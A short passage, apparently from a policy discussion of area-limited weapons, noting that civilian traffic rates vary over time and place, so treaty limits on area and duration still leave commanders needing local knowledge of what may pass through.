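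The calculation assumes that the rate is the same everywhere and at all times, but it will vary. A road that is empty at night may be full of civilian cars in the morning. A treaty could set maximum areas and durations, but a commander would still need to know what was likely to pass through the specific area while the weapon was active.
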